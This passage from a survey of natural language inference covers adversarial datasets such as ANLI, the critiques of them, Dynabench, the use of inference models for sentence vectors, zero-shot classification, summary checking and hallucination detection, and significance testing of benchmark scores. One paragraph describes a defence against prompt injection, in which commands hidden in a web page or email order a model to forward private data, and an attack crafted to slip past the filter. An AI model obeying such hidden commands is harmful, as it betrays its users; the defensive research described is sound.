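| The same size, with ANLI swapped in | 73.3% | 42.4% | 40.5% | 93.3% | 90.8% |

"Adversarial NLI" describes its data as improving performance "including on SNLI and MNLI", but the gain on those two is at most 0.1 points. In a second comparison with less training data, swapping in adversarial pairs raised the score on MultiNLI's matched set by 0.5 points and lowered it on SNLI by 0.2. It is fairer to say that replacing a sixth of the ordinary pairs with adversarial ones barely changes scores on ordinary tests and adds 9 to 25 points on adversarial ones. That is useful to a developer who cares about hard cases, but the hypothesis-only scores suggest that much of the gain may come from learning how ANLI's writers write.

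Training on ANLI improved RoBERTa unevenly on older difficult tests. Its score rose from 84.5% to 84.7% on SNLI-Hard and from 62.1% to 80.6% on the numerical stress test.

Nie and colleagues compared training on equal numbers of confirmed errors and unconfirmed pairs, and found the confirmed errors much more useful. By the later rounds, a model trained only on unconfirmed pairs did no better than chance on the development set. Most of the training set is unconfirmed, so a smaller set with more checking might have been a better use of the money.

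### What the pairs test

The gain in numerical reasoning reflects what the writers wrote about. Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, labelled each of the 3,200 development pairs with the one or more kinds of inference it requires. One linguist with ten years' experience did this by hand over several hundred hours.

| Kind of inference | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
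|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Basic: word meaning, negation, comparison, "and" and "or" | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Reference: who or what a name or pronoun means | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Tricky: changes of word order, hints, wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Reasoning with plausibility or outside facts | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |

A second linguist labelled 200 of the pairs and agreed with the first on 92% of decisions about these broad kinds and 75% of decisions about the finer subdivisions. Williams, Thrush and Kiela compare these figures with a chance level of 50%, which is too low for rare kinds, because two people who hardly ever use a label will agree nearly all the time by chance.

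Nie and colleagues had earlier analysed 500 pairs from each round. The share of round 3 pairs involving numbers is 10% in their table but 17% in their text. The complete count gives a higher share than either.

In theory, writers find a weakness, the next opponent trains on the resulting pairs, and the writers have to look for something else. However, the share of numerical pairs fell mostly because the passages changed. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and 39.7% of the pairs based on Wikipedia involve numbers, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to articles and 3.5% for fiction. The share fell by only two points between rounds 1 and 2, when the opponent had learned from the first round but the passages still came from Wikipedia, and the big drop came when the passages changed.

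Numbers may also be a new cue in ANLI. Only 17% of the numerical pairs in round 1 are neutral, so a model can guess entailment or contradiction when a hypothesis contains an age or a date.

Williams, Thrush and Kiela found that reference was the hardest kind of inference overall for the models they tested, followed by the tricky and reasoning kinds. A typical reasoning pair from round 3 is based on a news report about a goose that ran onto a rugby field. The crowd chants the bird's name, and the hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew its name. The correct label is entailment, but the model answered "neutral".

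In other pairs the model's answer is easier to defend. In one story, a man answering a survey gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing". The model predicted entailment, which is correct in strict logic, since anyone who shares all of it shares some. The writer and both checkers chose contradiction because "some" usually suggests "not all". A pair like this gets into the test set because the model's label fits a different standard from the people's.

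Some labels have also become wrong over time. One passage is about a 2004 remake of the 1978 horror film *Toolbox Murders*, and the hypothesis says the film is both 41 and 15 years old. This was an entailment when the worker wrote it in 2019, but a model that assumes it is 2026 should disagree. The linguist disputed the gold label of 2% to 3% of pairs and marked about another 3% as ambiguous. These pairs could account for most of the remaining errors of a model that scores in the nineties.

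### The case against testing on one model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that ordinary benchmarks no longer worked well but rejected adversarial collection as the remedy. They argued that collecting pairs on which current models fail is neither necessary nor sufficient for making a useful test.

One objection to such a test is that a developer can top its leaderboard with a model that is merely different from the model it was written against, for example by pretraining on different text. Suppose two models each get 90 of 100 pairs right, with no mistakes in common. On a test built from the first model's ten mistakes, the first model gets 0% and the second gets 100%, although they are equally good. RoBERTa's varying lead over BERT on ANLI is a milder case of the same effect.

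Bowman and Dahl's other main objection is that a test made of one model's mistakes leaves out whatever that model can already do. If the model handles negation well, the test will contain few pairs about negation, and a later model that handles negation badly would go unnoticed. They wanted ordinary test sets with better design, more careful labels and enough pairs to detect small improvements. They thought these could be usefully supplemented by occasional contests in which people try to break several systems and compare how hard each is to break.

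Phang, Chen and colleagues, including Bowman, tested part of this argument in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). Most of their experiments used AFLite, the filtering method that removes easy pairs, because collecting new pairs for each of many opponents would have been expensive. They applied it to existing evaluation sets, including those of SNLI and MultiNLI, with each of 18 pretrained models in turn as the opponent. Then they scored all 18 models on the examples that remained.

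Filtering with a stronger model left harder pairs. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model, a version of DeBERTa. However, the models' ranking depended on which model was used for filtering, partly because their scores were now so close that a few pairs could change it. Nearly every model fell several places when the pairs were filtered with its own pretrained version, and none rose. Filtering also favoured pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed.

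That last problem applies less to ANLI, because people had to confirm the writer's label before a pair could enter the test set. ANLI did show the bias against the opponent, however. Phang and colleagues trained models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI's development sets. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance and the largest DeBERTa models did better, but RoBERTa, the opponent in those rounds, scored markedly below chance. The researchers advised against measuring an adversarial dataset's difficulty with the model used as its opponent, but cautioned that two opponents were too few to settle how strong the bias is in datasets that people write.

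DeBERTa's result also partly supports ANLI. None of ANLI's examples were written against DeBERTa, and it hadn't trained on any of them, but it still beat the weaker models, as it does on ordinary tests. ANLI can therefore rank models that have little in common with BERT and RoBERTa, but it is a poor way to compare those two with each other or with anything else. The objection about coverage still applies when testing newer models, because ANLI lacks the same kinds of pair.

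### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Bowman and Dahl were writing about tests, and whether adversarial pairs are better for training is a separate question. Three rounds may be too few to answer it, because writers might concentrate on a few odd weaknesses in the model at first and cover the whole task only over time. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021). To make this feasible, they used only ten passages, all from Project Gutenberg books, and two labels. Three of the four researchers also worked on Dynabench, the platform for adversarial collection described below.

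They collected three datasets in parallel, with separate workers for each:

- In the ordinary condition, workers wrote hypotheses without a model.
- In the static condition, they wrote against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout.
- In the dynamic condition, the researchers retrained the model on the new pairs after every round.

Each condition produced 550 hypotheses a round, about 11,000 in all. The checks were stricter than ANLI's. At least three checkers labelled every hypothesis, including those the model got right. Wallace and colleagues kept a pair only if all three checkers, or four of five, agreed, which left about 7,000 pairs in each condition.

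For the test, they and five other researchers wrote 1,000 new pairs about the same ten passages without using a model, so the test doesn't favour pairs that one particular model gets wrong. They then dropped 21 pairs because crowd workers mostly disagreed with the labels.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary pairs was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, and by round 20 the model trained on the dynamic data was the best, at 84.4%. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary pairs, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. Individual crowd workers averaged 93.2%, so the best model was still well short of people even with some 700 training pairs per passage.

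The adversarial hypotheses were also more varied and more complex, averaging 12.1 words against 10.1 for the ordinary ones. A hypothesis-only model got 69.7% on the adversarial data and 75.4% on the ordinary data. Both scores are high for two labels, but they probably reflect more than the writers' habits. With only ten passages, a hypothesis about Michael Faraday's mother can be matched to its passage, and the model could memorise facts about Faraday from the other training pairs.

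Two further results limit how much this supports adversarial collection. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT, which had not been an opponent, it got 83.1% with the ordinary data and 85.8% with the dynamic data. The 2.7-point gap is about half of RoBERTa's, so part of the benefit seems to be specific to the opponent. None of the three datasets made RoBERTa better on HANS or on MultiNLI's mismatched test set. The experiment shows that a model can learn more about ten passages from adversarial pairs than from ordinary ones, but not whether that advantage would carry over to new text if people wrote about thousands of passages.

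Each adversarial pair also costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, because it takes longer to write and check. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial pairs are still a better use of money over many rounds, since adding more ordinary pairs stopped helping. By the same reasoning, someone who can only afford a few hundred pairs should collect ordinary ones.

### What became of Dynabench

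Nie and colleagues had meant to add a new round to ANLI whenever models caught up. Facebook's AI researchers built a website, Dynabench, for this purpose, and Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* announced it on 24 September 2020. Volunteers or paid workers could type in examples, see at once whether a current model got them wrong, and check one another's entries. The site started with four tasks, which were inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech.

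*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes a fourth inference round meant to fix some of the problems with the first three. The opponent was a pair of models with different architectures, to make the data depend less on either, and the passages came from a wider selection of Wikipedia's featured articles. By then the platform listed 170,294 inference pairs, only about a thousand more than ANLI's first three rounds contain, and a confirmed error rate of 33.2% for inference. That rate probably describes the fourth round alone. It can't be the average over all four, because the first three rounds supply nearly all the pairs and their rate was 9.5%.

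Kiela and colleagues conceded that writers who try to beat a model may produce unnatural text, and that no set of current models can stand in for future ones. They recommended mixing adversarial and ordinary data in training, and testing on every round as well as on good fixed test sets. To the complaint that nobody can compare scores when the test keeps changing, they replied that machine translation contests had changed their test sets every year without much trouble. The PASCAL challenges had also changed their test sets every year, which made it hard to tell how much systems had improved.

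"Adversarial NLI" estimates that writing and checking one pair cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and $1.00 for ANLI. It predicts that the cost will rise as models improve, because more attempts will fail, but suggests that longer-lasting tests may make up for it.

The platform's own ranking of inference models mixed tests, as they had advised. According to *Dynaboard* (2021), it combined SNLI, both MultiNLI test sets and the three ANLI rounds, so a model couldn't reach the top merely by avoiding RoBERTa's mistakes. *Dynatask* (2022) describes tools that let other researchers set up their own tasks. Some used the site only to host models and leaderboards, without collecting data.

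The industry consortium MLCommons later took over development of Dynabench, and counted more than 1,800 registered users and 500,000 examples across all tasks. The site then hosted DataPerf, a set of contests about choosing and improving training data. It also ran the leaderboards for a contest in training language models on small amounts of text, as *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports. MLCommons then merged the Dynabench and DataPerf groups into one working group on data. The group's page, MLCommons' *Data-centric ML*, still presents adversarial collection as its central idea, but the group's plans cover safety, science and the quality of web text, and don't mention inference. The group also lists finding sustainable funding among its open objectives.

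## What are inference-trained models used for outside the benchmarks?

Developers had put the datasets to other uses by the time Dynabench's plans stopped mentioning inference. A model that can tell whether one text follows from another can sort documents by topic or check a summary against its source. Developers can also use the labelled pairs to train models that don't output inference labels.

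### Sentence vectors

BERT and similar models process both sentences of a pair together, which makes them accurate but slow. Finding the two most similar sentences among 10,000 would require running BERT on every possible pair, nearly 50 million in all. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, estimate that this would take about 65 hours on one graphics processor. A model that turns each sentence into a vector separately runs only 10,000 times, which took them about five seconds, and comparing the vectors took a hundredth of a second.

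A sentence encoder has to learn to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Bowman and colleagues' 2015 networks encoded each sentence separately, but only to predict SNLI's labels. In *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017) tested whether such vectors were useful for other tasks. Their model, InferSent, runs the same bidirectional LSTM over the premise and the hypothesis to get two vectors, *u* and *v*, of 4,096 numbers each. A classifier predicts the label from *u*, *v*, the absolute difference between them and their entry-by-entry product. After training, Conneau and colleagues discarded this classifier, froze the LSTM and trained only a simple classifier on its vectors for each new task.

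The table gives accuracy on four of their twelve tasks. SkipThought, the main competing model, learned from 64 million sentences in books by predicting the sentences around each one.

| Sentence vectors | Film reviews | Product reviews | Type of question | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 78.7% | 78.5% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| LSTM with random weights | 77.5% | 81.3% | 85.8% | 83.4% |
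| SkipThought | 76.5% | 80.1% | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| InferSent, SNLI | 79.9% | 84.6% | 88.7% | 86.3% |
| InferSent, SNLI and MultiNLI | 81.1% | 86.3% | 88.2% | 86.3% |

InferSent trained in under a day, compared with a month for the best version of SkipThought, and did better on most tasks. On SICK, it also scored 5.5 points higher than Bowman and colleagues' LSTM, which was trained on SNLI and then SICK. But pretrained word vectors account for most of these scores, as the random-weights row shows. An LSTM with untrained weights beat SkipThought on three of the four tasks, and training on SNLI and MultiNLI raised its scores by only 2.4 to 5 points.

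Reimers and Gurevych replaced the LSTM with BERT and averaged its output vectors for the words of a sentence into one sentence vector. Training for one pass through SNLI and MultiNLI took less than 20 minutes. They tested the vectors on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. For each pair they computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score is 100 times the correlation between the ranking of pairs by cosine and the ranking by people. The table gives the average score over seven test sets.

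| Sentence vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT without further training, output averaged | 54.8 |
| Average of word vectors | 61.3 |
| InferSent | 65.0 |
| Sentence-BERT | 74.9 |
| SimCSE without labels | 76.3 |
| SimCSE with inference pairs | 81.6 |

Without training for this purpose, BERT did worse than a plain average of word vectors. Encoding sentences separately also lowers scores. On one of the seven test sets, after training on inference pairs and then on that set's own examples, BERT scored 88.3 when it saw both sentences together and 85.4 when it encoded them separately.

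### How the contrastive loss uses the labels

InferSent and Sentence-BERT learn to classify pairs, although their users only want to compare vectors. Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, trained the comparison directly. For each premise, the entailed hypothesis is the positive, whose vector should be close to the premise's. The contradicting hypothesis is the hard negative, whose vector should be further away. The hypotheses of all the other premises in the same training batch serve as easy negatives. With *N* premises in the batch, the loss for premise *i* is:

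ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(s(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ ( exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) + exp(s(hᵢ, hⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ]

Here hᵢ, hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the vectors of the premise, its entailed hypothesis and its contradicting hypothesis. *s* is cosine similarity, and the sum runs over all *N* premises. The temperature τ, which Gao and colleagues set to 0.05, magnifies small differences in similarity. The loss is near zero when the entailed hypothesis is much closer to the premise than any other hypothesis in the batch.

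Suppose a batch has two premises, the dogs running through a field from SNLI's instructions and the ferry delayed by fog. For the dogs, the positive is "There are animals outdoors" and the hard negative is "The pets are sitting on a couch". Say the cosines with the premise are 0.80 for the animals, 0.70 for the couch, and 0.10 and 0.05 for the two ferry hypotheses. Dividing by 0.05 gives 16, 14, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 8.9 million, 1.2 million, 7 and 3, so the positive's share of their sum is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Without the couch sentence, the share would be above 0.99999 and the model would have almost nothing to learn from this premise, because ferries are easy to tell from dogs. The couch sentence is about the same animals, so its vector starts out close to the premise's, and the loss pushes it away.

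On a development set, training with entailment pairs alone scored 84.9, and adding the contradictions raised this to 86.2. Adding neutral hypotheses as further negatives lowered it to 85.3, so the final model doesn't use the neutral pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. Adding ANLI didn't help either. Inference pairs also worked better than the same number of matching Quora questions or captions of the same photo (84.1 against 81.8 and 81.5). Gao and colleagues think this is partly because premises and entailed hypotheses share fewer words than matching questions do, so a model gains less by counting shared words.

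The labels matter less than these comparisons suggest. In the version without labels, Gao and colleagues ran each sentence through BERT twice, with a different random part of the network switched off each time, and used the two resulting vectors as the positive pair. The resulting model beat Sentence-BERT, which had been trained on nearly a million labelled pairs.

Cosine similarity also loses the direction of entailment. "Dogs are running through a field" entails "Animals are outdoors", but the reverse is false, and the cosine is the same either way. *Focus On Facts* (2026) deliberately trains a model for symmetry. The model learns to give two texts similar vectors only if they express the same facts, so any missing or added fact lowers their similarity. A classifier using the original model's vectors got 71% on SNLI, but only 53% with the retrained ones. Entailed hypotheses often leave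 out facts from the premise, so such a model treats them as mismatches too.

By 2026, inference pairs were a small part of what sentence-vector models trained on. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding-based In-Context Prompt Training for Enhancing LLMs as Text Encoders*, fine-tuned language models with about 7 to 8 billion weights on about 1.5 million examples from fourteen datasets. Most of the datasets pair questions with passages that answer them, and one is SimCSE's set of inference pairs. The loss is nearly the same as SimCSE's, with the same temperature. On similarity tests, SimCSE scores 79.1 and their best model 85.5, but on finding relevant documents, SimCSE scores 21.8 and their best model 56.9. Training on pairs of short sentences evidently prepares a model poorly for matching questions with passages, which explains why developers added the other data.

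### Sorting text without labelled examples

Inference-trained models can classify text by topic without the labelled examples that a conventional classifier needs. *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* (Yin, Hay and Roth, 2019) treats the text as the premise and turns each label into a hypothesis, such as "this text is about sports" or "this text is about health". The program picks the label whose hypothesis gets the highest entailment probability. A user can add a label by writing another hypothesis. The same method works for other kinds of label, with hypotheses such as "this text expresses anger" or "the people there need shelter".

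Yin and colleagues trained a separate BERT model on each of three inference datasets, merging the neutral and contradiction labels. They tested the models on Yahoo questions, emotional texts and descriptions of emergencies, without training them on labelled examples of these tasks. They measured accuracy for classifying the Yahoo questions by topic and an F-measure for the other two tasks.

| Model | Topic | Emotion | Emergency |
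|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 10.0 | 5.9 | 11.0 |
| Similarity of word vectors | 35.7 | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI | 37.9 | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| BERT trained on FEVER | 40.1 | 24.7 | 21.0 |
| BERT trained on RTE | 43.8 | 12.6 | 37.2 |
| The three combined | 45.7 | 25.2 | 38.0 |
| BERT trained on Wikipedia categories | 52.1 | 21.2 | 27.7 |

The model trained on RTE did better than the MultiNLI model on topics and emergencies, but worse on emotions, even though RTE has fewer than 1% as many training pairs. Yin and colleagues guessed that the emergency pairs resemble RTE's, but left the question open. The wording of the hypothesis also mattered. When they replaced each topic name, such as "sports", with its dictionary definition, the MultiNLI model's accuracy fell from 43.4% to 17.2%.

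These scores are low, but ordinary training only helps with the labels it covers. BERT trained on 130,000 examples of each of five Yahoo topics scored 72.6% on those topics and 44.3% on the other five. Training it on MultiNLI first raised its score on the other five to 52.1%.

The method spread because it was convenient. The zero-shot classification tool in Hugging Face's widely used software library runs on a version of BART, another pretrained transformer, that was trained on MultiNLI. *LIME* (2022) warned that such classifiers rely heavily on word patterns, so their accuracy varies a lot between subjects. They are also slow when there are many labels, because the model runs once for each label. For example, a bank that sorts customers' questions into 77 types needs 77 runs per question.

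*BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) compared 38 models on 22 classification datasets without giving them any labelled examples. It scored each model by its F-measure, averaged over labels and then over datasets.

| Kind of model | Best of its kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference model | DeBERTa-v3, larger version | 0.60 |
| Sentence vectors | GTE-large | 0.62 |
| Prompted language model | Mistral Nemo, 12 billion weights | 0.67 |
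| Reranker | Qwen3-Reranker, 8 billion weights | 0.72 |

A reranker is a model trained to judge how relevant a document is to a search query. In classification, the text is the query and the label descriptions are the documents. Aarab trained the DeBERTa model on five inference datasets, including MultiNLI, ANLI and WANLI, but left out SNLI because of doubts about its quality and label bias. The BART model from the popular tool scored 0.51.

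Aarab concludes that inference models have reached a plateau even as they grow. The evidence for that is weak, since the larger DeBERTa beat the smaller one by 0.59 to 0.55, and the inference models have only a few hundred million weights. The comparison includes no 8-billion-weight model trained on inference pairs alone. The fairest match for the inference models is the smallest Qwen3 reranker, which has 0.6 billion weights and scored 0.61. At similar sizes the approaches are nearly tied, so a developer who needs a small model loses little by using an inference model. The largest language model tested has 12 billion weights because Aarab was interested in fast, cheap systems, so the results don't cover the strongest models of 2026.

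### Checking generated text against its source

A summary should contain only what the document supports, which is close to the definition of entailment. But the first attempts to use inference models to check summaries failed. One in 2019 used an inference model to choose among candidate summaries, and this increased the number of errors. Another found that such models correctly distinguished consistent summaries from inconsistent ones 52% of the time.

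Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, traced the problem to length. Most premises in the inference datasets are single sentences, while a news article can run to 50 sentences or more. In one of their examples, the last of a summary's three sentences has no support in the article. Given the whole article as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, a strong inference model put the probability of entailment at 0.91. They then ran the same model on every pairing of one article sentence with one summary sentence:

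| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Article sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Article sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The highest value in each column is the best support for that summary sentence, and the average of the three, 0.67, is the summary's score. Without the bad sentence it would be 0.985. A second version uses all the values in a column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 bands and learns a weight for each band from 10,000 summaries, some of which a program had corrupted.

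This second version got 74.4% balanced accuracy on six collections of human-checked summaries, five points higher than earlier methods. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones, so a program that approves everything gets 50%. This average is needed because 91% of the summaries in one collection are consistent and only 7% in another.

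Splitting the text also causes problems when a claim combines facts from two article sentences, because neither sentence entails it alone. Averaging the scores can hide an error in a long summary. If nine sentences score 0.98 and a tenth scores 0.04, the summary gets 0.89, so anyone who cares about single false claims should also look at the lowest score.

*TRUE* (2022) compared methods of this kind across tasks that included summaries and dialogue. Methods based on inference, and methods that generate questions and compare the answers from the two texts, did better than the rest, and combining them worked best. Long inputs remained a problem. An 11-billion-weight version of T5 fine-tuned on ANLI was one of the strongest checkers, perhaps partly because ANLI's passages are longer than MultiNLI's premises.

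Later checkers kept the entailment question but changed the training data. For *TrueTeacher* (2023), a large language model labelled summaries that other models had written, and a smaller model trained on those labels. The smaller model beat both the ANLI-trained T5 and the model that had supplied the labels. In 2024, Liyan Tang, Philippe Laban and Greg Durrett released MiniCheck, which judges whether a document supports a claim. They trained it on errors that GPT-4 had written into text on request and on a sample of ANLI's crowd-written pairs. With 770 million weights, it matched GPT-4's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. Developers can now cheaply generate examples with long documents, which SNLI and MultiNLI lacked.

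### Measuring a model's uncertainty

When a language model answers a question from memory, a checker has no source to compare the answer with, but it can compare the model's answers with one another. If the model gives ten unrelated answers when asked the same question ten times, it is probably guessing. Comparing the answers as strings is not enough, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

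Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. Entailment has to hold in both directions because "She was born in Leeds in 1942" entails "She was born in 1942", but the second answer gives less information. Either an inference classifier or a prompted language model can make these judgements. Semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

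H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of the answers in group *c*. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0, even if the wording differs. If nine agree and one differs, H is 0.33 (using natural logarithms). If the answers fall into groups of four, three, two and one, H is 1.28.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six language models on five sets of questions and measured how well semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones. The average AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The method detects guesses but misses errors that a model makes consistently. If a model learned a false date from its training text, it will give that date all ten times, and its semantic entropy will be 0. The method also takes about ten times as much computation per answer. Jannik Kossen and colleagues reduced that computation the same year by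 training small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activity during a single answer.

### Filtering instructions out of untrusted text

*A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (Datta, Umble and colleagues, 2026) proposes using an inference model to protect language models from commands hidden in the text they read. A language model that summarises a web page or an email receives the user's instruction and the outside text in one input, and an attacker can hide commands in that text, such as an order to forward private data. The paper's filter, SONAR, runs before the language model. An inference model scores each sentence of the outside text for entailment and contradiction against the user's instruction and nearby sentences. SONAR then deletes sentences that don't fit the task, along with the neighbours most closely connected to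 them, and passes the rest to the language model.

The argument for using an inference model as a defence is that it can only output three probabilities, so an attacker can't persuade it to carry out a command. Datta and colleagues report that attacks almost never succeeded against SONAR, which outperformed nine other defences. An attacker can still try to write a command that the model scores as harmless, and the researchers tested one such attack, which optimises the text against the inference model. This risk matters because a few added words can easily mislead inference models.

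## How large must a score difference be to mean anything?

Many comparisons between inference models rest on a gap of one to four points. Some of those gaps would disappear or reverse if researchers tested the same models on new pairs of the same kind or retrained them with a different random seed.

### How far luck can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. A model has a true accuracy *p* on the whole pool, and its score on *n* questions differs from *p* depending on which questions ended up in the sample. If every answer is either right or wrong, the typical size of this difference is the standard error:

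SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

About 95% of samples give a score within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. Researchers don't know *p*, so they substitute the observed score and report that score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors as a 95% confidence interval.

The formula reproduces both thresholds that the organisers of the first PASCAL challenge gave for beating chance. With 800 pairs and chance at 50%, the standard error is √(0.25/800), or 1.77 points. A guesser's score falls more than 1.96 standard errors from 50% only 5% of the time, and 1.96 × 1.77 is 3.5, so the threshold at the 5% level is 53.5%. At the 1% level the multiplier is 2.58 and the threshold is 54.6%.

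Twenty-five of the 2005 runs labelled all 800 pairs, and 16 of them, from ten groups, scored above 53.5%. If all 25 had been guessing, fewer than one would have scored that high on average. But the best of 25 guessing runs would score about 53.5% on average, so the top score in a large contest usually overstates the winner's accuracy a little.

Telling two runs apart is harder than telling one from chance, because both scores have errors. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). For two runs in the 2005 challenge that is about 2.5 points, so a gap must reach almost 5 points to count as significant. The two best runs scored 58.6% and the next 13 scored between 55.1% and 56.6%, so by this test the order of the first 15 runs means little. The organisers described the differences between systems as "small, though significant", which is right when comparing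 the top of the list with the bottom.

Larger test sets narrow the interval, but slowly. Halving it takes four times as many pairs.

| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE's RTE development set | 277 | 85% | ±4.2 points |
| RTE-1 | 800 | 50% | ±3.5 points |
| Round 1 or 2 of ANLI | 1,000 | 50% | ±3.1 points |
| All of ANLI | 3,200 | 50% | ±1.7 points |
| SNLI, or one MultiNLI test set | about 10,000 | 90% | ±0.6 points |

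Some of the ANLI differences that Nie and colleagues reported are too small to be significant, which on rounds 2 and 3 takes about 4 points if the scores are treated as independent. RoBERTa gained only 2.6 points on round 2 and 1.6 on round 3 from seeing the passage, so the passage may not have helped at all. XLNet's leads over RoBERTa on the same rounds, 1.8 and 3.9 points, also fall short. But RoBERTa's 16-point lead over BERT on round 1 is far too large to be luck.

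The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and inference pairs often aren't. Pairs in SNLI share a premise in groups of three, and XNLI has the same pairs in 15 languages. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, which grows when a model tends to get related questions right or wrong together. On MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages, the clustered error was 1.62 points, compared with 0.86 from the simple formula. On a reading test with many questions per passage, it was three times as large as the simple formula's. HANS is probably an extreme case, because its 30,000 pairs come from 30 templates and a model often gets nearly all the pairs from one template right or nearly all wrong.

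### Comparing two models on the same pairs

Two models usually find the same pairs easy and the same pairs hard. A paired test uses this by looking only at the pairs on which one model is right and the other wrong. The standard version is McNemar's test. If the new model alone is right on *b* pairs and the old one alone on *c*, the test computes:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

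*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives an example with 500 test items, where the new model is truly better by 2 points and the two models are both right or both wrong on 90% of items. On average, the new model alone is right on 30 items and the old one alone on 20. This gives χ² = 10²/50 = 2, which is not significant. With 2,000 items, the counts are 120 and 80, and χ² is 8, which is significant.

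Real samples vary around these averages, so Card and colleagues simulated thousands of them to estimate the test's power, the probability that it detects a real difference. Power was about 25% with 500 items and nearly 80% with 2,000. Researchers often treat 80% as the minimum. Low power also makes significant results exaggerate the difference. With 500 items, only samples with an unusually large lead for the new model pass the test, and the lead in those samples averages almost 4 points, about twice its true size.

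Pairing helps most when the models agree often. If the two models in the example score around 80%, treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 points for the gap, and pairing them gives 1.4 points. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items instead of 90%, 500 items would be enough to detect the 2-point difference.

Some of the 2005 score differences might also be significant in a paired test. The winners' lead of 3.5 points over the 55.1% run would be significant if the two programs gave the same label to at least three quarters of the pairs. The organisers' table lists only total scores, so it doesn't show how often the programs agreed.

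### How many published improvements could the tests detect?

Card and colleagues collected 57 claims of a new best result on GLUE tasks from 14 papers, most of which reported no significance test. They did not have the models' answers, so they used the answers of ten other strong systems to estimate how often the models would agree. By this estimate, only 46% of the claimed improvements had adequate power, and about 51% would have been significant. So roughly half the improvements were too small for their test sets to detect reliably, and the reported scores were poor evidence for them, though they may still be real.

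The inference tasks did better than that average suggests. The table gives the smallest true improvement over the best system of May 2020 that each test set could detect with 80% power, and the average improvement that papers claimed.

| Task | Test items | Smallest detectable improvement | Average claimed improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 points | 3.89 points |
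| QNLI | 5,463 | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| MultiNLI matched | 9,796 | 0.67 points | 0.97 points |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 9,847 | 0.68 points | 1.29 points |

Only WNLI was far too small to detect improvements of the size claimed. But many of those improvements were over weaker, earlier systems, and Card and colleagues expected later gains to be smaller. On MultiNLI, the claimed improvements were already only slightly larger than the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. T5 and people later scored nearly the same on the matched set, but this could not show which was better, because the human score came from at most 500 pairs and has a margin of error of at least 2.4 points either way.

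Comparing many models at once makes chance findings more likely. Six models make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54% chance that at least one gap looked significant at the 5% level. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six openly available models on 1,497 exam questions and concluded that claims about how models rank hold up only if the analysis accounts for both pairing and the number of comparisons.

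These methods are old and need little computation, but few researchers use them. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers published up to 2024 that introduced language-model benchmarks. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### What more test pairs cannot fix

A confidence interval of this kind describes one trained model. Researchers usually want to know something broader, such as whether BERT is better than ESIM, and training BERT twice gives two different models.

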